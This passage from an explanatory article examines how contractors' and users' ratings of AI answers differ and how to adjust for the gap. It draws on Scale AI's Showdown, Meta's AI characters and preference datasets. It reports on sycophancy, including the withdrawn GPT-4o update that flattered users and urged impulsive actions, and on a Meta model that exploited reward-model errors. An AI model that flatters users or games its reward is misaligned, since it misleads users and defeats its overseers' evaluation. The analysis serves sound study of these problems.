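| Contractors | 72% | 69% |
| Users | 70% | 66% |

Without the experiment, the company would know only that approval was 72% among contractors in the paid task and 66% among users in the product. The other two figures show that contractors' approval is 2 points higher than users' in the paid task and 3 points higher in the product. Approval is lower in the product than in the paid task by 3 points among contractors and 4 among users. The difference between contractors and users therefore accounts for 2 or 3 points of the 6-point gap, and the difference in mode (paid task or product) accounts for the rest.

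If most of the gap comes from mode, the company can try changing the instructions or the interface. If most of it comes from who the raters are, the company needs to recruit different contractors or weight the scores of the ones it has. To find out which feature of the setting matters, it could vary payment, instructions and interface independently. With two versions of each, that takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.

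The company can also use the gap to predict users' ratings of a new model. If contractors approve of 80% of its answers to routine prompts and 70% of its answers to difficult ones, their score weighted to the users' mix of prompts is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74%. The company then subtracts 6 points for the differences in people and mode, and predicts 68%. This assumes that the gap is the same for the new model, which may be false if users like its style more than contractors do. The company could use anchor items from several models to measure how much the gap varies.

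### What these designs assume

A contractor who judges an answer to someone else's prompt doesn't know why that person asked. A user may ask for a summary of a rental contract to find out how much notice to give. If the summary leaves out the notice period, she will find it useless, while a contractor may find it clear and accurate. Another user who judges the same answer doesn't know her purpose either, so anchor items measure how outsiders see an answer.

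The company could measure how knowing the purpose of a question affects ratings by having the person who asked it, another user and a contractor each rate the answer in the same setting. The difference between the two users' ratings would reflect the asker's knowledge of the purpose, and the difference between the second user's rating and the contractor's would reflect the difference between the rater pools. The company could also ask users to add a sentence about what they need, although writing it might change how they judge the answer.

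Anchor items must also resemble the prompts the company cares about. Users are unlikely to share their most private conversations with contractors, and the gap between the two groups' scores may be different for medical or personal questions than for those users are willing to share.

Random assignment has a different weakness because people must agree to take part. Users who accept a paid rating task may be more patient than those who refuse, so the result describes only those who accept. If each person rates in both settings, the first setting may also influence their ratings in the second, so the company should randomise the order. An experimenter also cannot give a contractor a real need for an answer, since a contractor who invents a problem to ask about inside the product is still doing a task.

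Chiang and colleagues used anchor items to compare Berkeley students' ratings with users' ratings. The students preferred the better model more strongly, but the test can't show whether this was because of their expertise, because they used a search engine or because they hadn't written the prompts.

An earlier comparison held more things constant but did not include users. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, compared contractors who had supplied training data with contractors who had not. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at similar rates, which suggested that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the customers would have preferred.

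The following cases show how far contractors' and users' ratings can differ, or how well one predicts the other. They don't fully explain the differences because none randomly assigned the same people to different settings.

### Contractors who vote as users

Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, resembles the case of contractors rating inside a product. Its voters come from Outlier, the company's platform for contractors. Gu (2025) explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that Scale AI gives them free access to leading models for their everyday work through an application called Playground. They can opt out of voting altogether. Gu, a product manager at the company, described participation as "voluntary and unpaid" in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

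Users also have a reason to vote carefully. The conversation continues from the answer they chose, so a careless vote can leave them with a worse answer.

Scale AI describes the voters as young and highly educated. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. About 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. The company reports that 88.6% have a college degree, but this includes the 32.0% it defines as currently enrolled in college. The other 56.6% are professionals who have completed a college programme and people who have, or are studying for, an advanced degree, so the share who have finished a degree may be closer to 57%.

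Not paying for votes removes one difference between contractors and users, but the voters are still people who signed up to work for a data company. They may bring habits from paid rating tasks, and free access to expensive models probably attracts people who use AI a lot. Scale AI argues that the voters are mostly casual users, because about 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons and people with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of all comparisons. A few frequent voters therefore don't dominate the ranking, but the voters may still differ from the users of other products.

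### GPT-5's low rank

In its November 2025 *SEAL Showdown* analysis, Scale AI looked at why OpenAI's GPT-5 did badly on Showdown. GPT-5 comes in a chat version, which answers without extended reasoning, and a reasoning version that developers can set to low, medium or high effort. The table compares Showdown's ranks with those in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from around mid-October 2025.

| Model | Showdown, with style control | Showdown, without style control | Arena, text |
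|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 | – |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 | – |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 | 20 | 86 |

The two sites put GPT-5's chat and high-effort versions in opposite orders. Arena ranks many more models than the 22 in Showdown's table, which changes what a given rank means but doesn't explain the reversal. On Arena, GPT-5 at high effort was 84 places above Llama 4 Maverick. On Showdown, the two were level without style control, and GPT-5 at high effort was three places lower with it.

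Scale AI first examined reasoning effort and concluded that GPT-5's rank falls as effort rises, with or without style control. The table supports this when style control is applied. Without it, the low-effort and medium-effort versions tie, and the high-effort version ranks below both.

Scale AI then checked whether the mix of prompts explained the poor results, since OpenAI had designed the reasoning version with coding in mind. It ranked 18 models separately on coding and other prompts. GPT-5 at medium effort came 16th on coding and 14th on the rest, and at high effort it came 18th and 17th. Only the low-effort version did better on coding, coming 8th instead of 10th. Giving more weight to coding would therefore not have improved the ranks of the medium-effort and high-effort versions. Scale AI cautions that coding questions in a chat may differ from GPT-5's work inside programming tools.

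To test the setting, Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts for comparing GPT-5 with 12 other models and to judge the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-5's win rate ranged from 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% against o4-mini. It lost more often than it won against every model except o4-mini. The company reports 846 comparisons in the text, but the counts for each opponent add up to 918. Weighted by those counts, GPT-5's overall win rate was about 35%. Each opponent had between 55 and 84 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the results against o4-mini, Llama 4 Maverick (46%) and o3 (45%), though not the overall result.

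Scale AI concludes that Showdown's setting does not explain the low rank. The test only partly supports this, because it changed the prompts as well as the setting, and the company doesn't report assigning people to the two settings at random. It also doesn't say whether the annotators came from the same network as Showdown's voters. If they did, a preference shared across that network could have produced both results.

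The results may differ from Arena's because Arena's visitors have different tastes or ask harder questions, or because a slow answer annoys people more in the middle of a conversation. The mix of prompts probably matters somewhat, because Arena's category rankings are less one-sided than its overall ranking. GPT-5 at high effort ranked above the chat version in one of the seven categories, below it in two and level with it in four. Having both sites' voters judge the same GPT-5 answers would show whether the people or their prompts cause the difference.

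Showdown's voters sometimes rank reasoning models high. In a 2026 ranking on a preview version of Scale Labs' site, a reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first and GPT-5.5 at medium effort came third. GPT-5's result may therefore have more to do with the model itself, such as how it formats or words its answers, than with a general dislike of reasoning.

### Contractors' preferences and users' behaviour at Meta

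Meta's work on AI characters gives better evidence that contractors' judgements can predict something about users. Nie and colleagues improved the characters using trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and signals from users' behaviour as a supplement. They then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, which randomly gave some users the new version and others the old one.

The researchers measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters during the week, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is how much people used the characters, averaged over only those who used them. Of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

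If the annotators' preferences had been irrelevant and each version had an even chance of success, at least seven of the eight would succeed only 3.5% of the time. However, Meta also let users ask a character for images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and had characters send images unprompted, which contributed to a further 2.1% rise. Meta did not compare these versions with one trained only on users' signals, so the results don't show that annotators are a better guide than users. Engagement also differs from approval, because people may spend longer with a character they would not rate highly.

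Before the launch, Meta had compared annotators' judgements with users' behaviour more directly. Annotators preferred each new version to the one before it, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. Small A/B tests of three of these versions also showed gains in engagement, though some could have been due to chance.

Version 12 was the exception after the launch, leaving breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowering depth by 2.9%. Meta had used reward models to compare each version's answers with its predecessor's on two sets of conversations, one from users and one from internal testers, including contractors and content specialists. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of cases on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations.

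Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model, producing answers that scored well on users' prompts without pleasing users. This version also used far more emoji than earlier ones. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, along with any win rate above 65%. A combined score could have hidden the problem, since the average of 70.7% and 43.7% is 57.2%, which looks like a normal success.

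### What users' signals record

Meta trained models to predict five signals from users:

| Signal | What the user does | How Meta interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Replies within 10 minutes | The answer was engaging |
| Love | Reacts with a "love" emoji | The answer was emotionally satisfying |
| Thumbs-up | Reacts with a thumbs-up | The answer was helpful or accurate |
| Thumbs-down | Reacts with a thumbs-down | The answer was poor, wrong or unhelpful |
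| Written feedback | Writes a comment on the answer | The answer needed improvement |

Only the continue and thumbs-up models performed consistently enough for Meta to use them, and only to help choose examples for training. In a small study, both tended to agree with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still considered models of users' signals unsuitable as a direct training target, for these reasons:

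- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reward the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals depends on what the user is doing. It differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a model can predict the signal from the activity without judging the answer.
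- A reaction may reflect satisfaction with earlier messages instead of the latest one.

The difference between activities is a case-mix problem, and a company can correct for it by comparing answers within each activity. It could also reduce the bias towards goodbyes by comparing answers at the same stage of a conversation. Earlier messages are harder to adjust for, because the model under comparison may have written them. In that case, adjusting for the user's mood could remove part of the model's real effect.

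Similar problems arise with votes on public websites. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026). They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because vote totals also depend on how many people saw the question and when. Even then, they treated votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of preference.

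### Careless votes

Users know what they wanted from an answer, but nobody checks how carefully they vote. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless voters in products such as ChatGPT, which sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Their method takes the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. It assumes that a user votes as follows:

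P(user prefers A) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the chance that a fully attentive user would prefer A. Attentiveness runs from 0, for someone who chooses at random, to 1. It works much like the slope in the earlier rating model.

Suppose attentive users prefer A 74% of the time. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would prefer A only 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 55% of the time. Over 50 votes, the attentive user would choose A about 37 times and the less attentive one about 27 times, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The company can estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, then how attentive each one probably is, and discard the votes of the least attentive.

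Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. A reward model supplied the attentive votes, and the rest were random. They then trained a language model on the votes, with and without those from the least attentive fifth of users. In four tests, removing those users raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. When A and B were equally good, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users both chose A half the time.

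These results show that the method works if people behave as the formula assumes, but real users may not. In its main form, the method assumes that all attentive users prefer A equally often. A careful user who likes B's style may choose A in only half of the comparisons and so look like someone who votes at random. Discarding that user's votes would remove a minority preference and make the user pool look more uniform than it is. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account when this assumption fails.

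The method also requires a value for p, because votes alone can't distinguish a small difference between the models from careless voting. If a user chooses A 60% of the time, p could be 0.6 with full attentiveness or 1 with attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of examples. With 50 examples and a true p of 0.74, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The experts' tastes would also become the standard for deciding which users are careful.

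Most users may not vote often enough for the method to work. On Showdown, about 60% of voters took part in three or fewer comparisons. With the figures above, an attentive user would choose A all three times in 41% of cases, and a careless one in 16%. A company could still estimate how common careless voting is across all its users, but it would have little basis for discarding any one person's votes.

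Contractors' judgements are also noisy, so they are an imperfect standard for checking users' votes. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers and trained reward models on the results. Depending on how they combined the judgements, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. When they tested it against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, accuracy stayed between 59% and 60%. A company that checks users' votes against a single contractor could mistake the contractor's noise for a difference between the pools.

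### Users who leave no feedback

Contractors rate every answer they are given, while most users leave no rating. This can create a gap between the two pools' scores even if their opinions are identical. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with model B's answers. Satisfied users leave a thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down 3% of the time. Out of 10,000 answers, B gets 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 57%, whereas contractors with the same opinions would give it 80%.

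Selective feedback can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model has 10,000 users, and 1% of satisfied users leave a thumbs-up while 3% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down. Model A satisfies 85% of its users, so it gets 85 thumbs-up and 45 thumbs-down, or 65% approval. Model B satisfies only 80%, but it ends its conversations with a warm goodbye, which raises its thumbs-up rate among satisfied users to 1.5%. B then gets 120 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, for a higher approval rate of 67%.

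Weighting by age, language or type of prompt would not correct this, because even within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users leave feedback at different rates. A company can learn more by inviting a random sample of users to rate an answer and recording how many decline. If 30% respond and 60% of those approve, the approval rate among everyone invited is between 18% and 88%, depending on what the others think. That range is too wide to be useful, but it narrows as more people respond.

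The company could offer a small reward to a randomly chosen half of the people it invites. If 60% of that half respond, compared with 30% of the other half, and approval is about the same in both, the people who respond only when offered a reward probably have similar opinions to those who respond without one. If approval differs, the company can't tell whether the extra respondents have different opinions or the reward influenced the ratings.

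## Training on an adjusted score

When developers train an AI system on a score, its answers move towards whatever the score rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If they only publish the score, an error of a few points misleads readers but doesn't change the system.

Developers usually limit this movement by penalising the system for departing from its original answers. Suppose a model's answers differ only in whether they flatter the user. At the end of training:

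odds of a flattering answer = original odds × e^(reward gap / strength of penalty)

If raters choose a flattering answer over a plainer one 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the flattering answer a reward 0.4 points higher. If the original model flatters in 20% of its answers, the trained model flatters in 40% with a penalty strength of 0.4. With a penalty strength of 0.1, it flatters in 93%, although raters still prefer the plainer answer 40% of the time.

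Real answers differ in many other ways, but a similar condition applies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises formal work by Shapira and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. To a first approximation, training makes a model endorse users' views more often if the answers that endorse them earn a higher average reward than its other answers.

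### Errors that all pools share

Weighting can correct a preference only if groups differ on it. The table shows how often two age groups choose a flattering answer over a plain one in two invented cases.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over | Result at 80% under 45 | Result at 50% under 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agree | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Groups differ | 65% | 45% | 61% | 55% |

Weighting changes the result only when the groups differ. It then shrinks the preference for flattery, but the older group would need more than 75% of the weight to reverse that preference. If every group preferred flattery even slightly, no set of weights could produce a majority for the plain answer.

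Recruiting more raters doesn't remove a shared error either. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging 100 independent raters reduces that to 2 points, but a 5-point error that everyone shares stays at 5. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that shared working conditions can produce such errors because these conditions affect many raters in the same way. Developers often use agreement between raters as a quality check, but raters who share an error can still agree with each other.

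Whether a shared preference is an error depends on how quality is defined. If quality means the average rating from the target population, and that whole population likes flattery, then flattery is part of quality. Calling that preference an error requires another standard, such as whether the answer is true or whether the user is still glad of the advice a month later.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

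On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

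The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

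For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a plain one on the main reward and 0.6 points higher on the thumbs reward. If thumbs make up 20% of the combined reward, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06 points higher, even though the users' opinions haven't changed.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that the wider evidence is mostly observational and often doesn't show whether the reward, the training method or a combination of the two is responsible.

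Weighting raters might have helped if the thumbs ratings came mainly from people who liked agreement more than most users do, or from conversations in which people especially wanted it. Companionship chats, for example, could have made up a much larger share of the ratings than of ChatGPT's use. Weighting would not have changed the balance between the thumbs reward and the main reward, and it could not have removed a liking for agreement that most users share.

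The trial before the release suggests that the problem went beyond unrepresentative thumbs ratings. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judged this trial partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial could have had the same flaw as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

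Most of OpenAI's remedies did not involve the rating data. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes what it measures but not whose ratings count.

### Flattery in three preference datasets

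If people generally preferred agreement, preference data should favor it even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. They used an AI model to label whether each user claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 answers, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

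The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
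| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that a model trained on many valid claims could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and then agree with false claims too.

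The datasets do not share the preference in the last row. If a developer combined Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena's votes would need to have less than 9% of the weight for the gap on those invalid claims to disappear. But the two datasets differ in more than their raters, so the row doesn't show that one pool likes flattery more than the other does.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative annotators and balancing the data by the validity and content of users' claims. Balancing the data adjusts the cases rather than the raters, so it could help even if all raters had the same tastes, by giving more weight to cases where they rewarded a correction. It would not help with claims on which every group of raters prefers to be told it is right.

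### How training and user profiles add to it

The same study used AI judges instead of human raters to test whether training amplifies a small bias in the reward. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. An AI model wrote two marking guides for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. For example, the guide emphasising supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each guide.

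After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.88% and 36.93%. By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. Because the researchers picked values likely to show the effect, the result shows that training can amplify such a bias but not how common it is. With 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were positive and others negative.

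Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a product gives the model information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

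Invented users state their views more clearly than real ones do, so the effect in products is probably smaller. It still matters for adjustment, because contractors who judge answers written without a profile never see answers written with one, and reweighting their ratings cannot supply that information.

### A small test of training on corrected ratings

PEBS, which corrects for each rater's use of the scale, has had one brief test of this kind. Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an existing reward model, with and without the correction. He used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far the model's answers had moved from the original. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the divergence reached 1.0, while the corrected reward did not.

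Raj preregistered the test but describes it in a single sentence. It used one model and one reward model, and he doesn't say how many training runs or prompts it included. He reports an advantage of 2.16 in the reward from a judge, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, but doesn't give the scale of that reward.

If one offset and one positive slope applied to every answer, correcting for them would have the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty, and would not change the best model at any given divergence. Any real advantage must therefore come from differences between raters' corrections or from how the training method behaves in practice. Repeating the test with several models would help show which.

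In a second experiment, Raj relabeled the preference pairs using corrected rewards and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in a single run. These figures measure how well the models predict people's choices, so they don't show that the models' answers improved. PEBS also doesn't correct for any taste for flattery that raters share.

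### Fitting a model to one pool

A developer can also fit a model to the prompts and tastes of a single pool. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment with three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

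| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. But MMLU is a weak check, because a model can get better at conversation without getting better at multiple-choice questions. Testing the model on another pool's prompts, with that pool judging the responses, would have been more informative.

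Prompts on the site also recur, which makes it easier to fit a model to them. Of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Developers can fit a model to a rater pool without training on the pool's data, by testing several versions and releasing the one the raters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and two different versions of a larger one, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

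Arena disputed much of this. It objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% relative gain in win rate isn't evidence about scores on the live site. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 private tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It said that any developer could test privately. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

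Arena's objection to the 112% figure is fair for the live leaderboard, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings. On private testing, the two sides are partly talking about different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note apparently from Arena, separates lucky scores from real differences between versions and says that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job. Fresh votes remove the luck, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so they cannot show whether a version chosen to please those visitors would please anyone else.

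### Coefficients that go out of date

An adjustment estimated on a model's old answers can be wrong for its new ones. Suppose users and contractors approve of flattering answers equally often, but users' approval rate for other answers is 8 percentage points lower. If 25% of answers are flattering, users' overall score is 0.75 × 8 = 6 points below the contractors', so the company subtracts 6 points from the contractors' score to predict the users'. If training then raises the share of flattering answers to 75%, the gap shrinks to 0.25 × 8 = 2 points, even though neither pool's tastes have changed. Subtracting 6 points now makes the predicted score 4 points too low.

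The same can happen to a coefficient for length. If developers train against a penalty for long answers, the model may first cut padding and then useful explanations, while the penalty still reflects the mix of the two in the old answers.

Old comparisons can distort a ranking too. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one kind to the other halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When they retired D at the halfway point, the final ranking put B and C too high and A and D too low. Real task mixes also shift. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Chatbot Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

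Hospitals face a milder version of this problem. CMS re-estimates its patient-mix coefficients every quarter, which keeps them in line with current patients and care. Training can change a model's answers within days, and it moves them towards whatever the current coefficients overvalue. A developer therefore needs to re-estimate based on how much the answers have changed rather than on a fixed schedule. Each time, the developer pauses training, has both pools rate a sample of the new answers, and recalculates the correction before continuing.
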